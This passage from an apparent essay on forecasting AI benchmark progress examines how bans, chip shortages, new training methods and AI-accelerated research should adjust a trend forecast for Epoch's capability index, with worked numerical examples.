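| An enforced worldwide ban on larger training runs | Yes | Slower progress, yes | Partly | Yes |
| A ban in one country | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A severe chip shortage | Yes | Slower progress, probably | No | Mostly |
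| A new training method | Partly | No | No | Seldom |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Partly | No | No | No |

Knowing the score of an unreleased model is the strongest case for overriding a trend model. Suppose the trend predicts a record of 170 points at the end of the year, but a company has already measured 178 on a model that it will release before then. Anyone who knows this should disregard the trend's prediction. OpenAI's staff were in this position with FrontierMath shortly before they announced o3's score. Such a score settles the forecast for that year but is much less useful for predicting the next year's record.

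A ban's effect on the trend depends on where it applies, because the trend follows the best model from any country. Suppose the record rises by 14 points a year, the leading country bans further development, and its nearest rival is nine months behind. If the rival keeps up the same pace, the record will stay flat for nine months and then rise again. After two years it will be up by 17.5 points instead of 28. A worldwide ban would do much more, but developers could still improve their algorithms within the permitted size, and some might break the rules. A bill that has not yet passed is only a reason to estimate its chance of passing.

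It is hard to estimate how much a chip shortage would slow progress. According to Alexander's figures, available computing power multiplies by about 3.6 each year, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. If a shortage stopped the growth in computing power, effective computation would still triple each year. If Epoch's index rises by the same amount for every tenfold increase in effective computation, it would then gain about 6.5 points a year instead of 14. If computing power still multiplied by 1.8 each year, the gain would be about 10 points. These figures assume that algorithms improve as fast as before, which is doubtful because researchers also need chips for their experiments.

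Some new training methods have changed the trend, as reasoning models did in 2024, but most don't. Suppose researchers have claimed five breakthroughs a year since 2010, or 80 in all, and two of them produced the two bends Alexander counts. The odds against the next one bending the trend would be 39 to 1. A forecaster should then expect a bend only if an early result is more than 39 times as common among methods that bend the trend as among those that don't. A good score on one benchmark is much weaker evidence than that. Large, repeated gains at several model sizes might be strong enough, but a company's own staff would usually see them first.

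A fact less decisive than a broken leg can still justify a smaller change to a forecast. Kahneman, in an extract in the McKinsey Quarterly, gives the example of guessing a woman's height. You would start with the average for women in her city and raise your guess on learning that her son plays centre for his school's basketball team, but you would not drop the average and rely on her son's height alone.

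AI that speeds up AI research calls for this kind of adjustment. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is a reason to give more weight to high scores next year. But METR could not fully separate AI's contribution from other causes, and Epoch's index had not risen above its trend by September. The index has been gaining 14 points a year and would gain 28 if the pace doubled. A forecaster who gave the doubling a one-in-four chance would expect a gain of 17.5 points, with a range that includes both 14 and 28.
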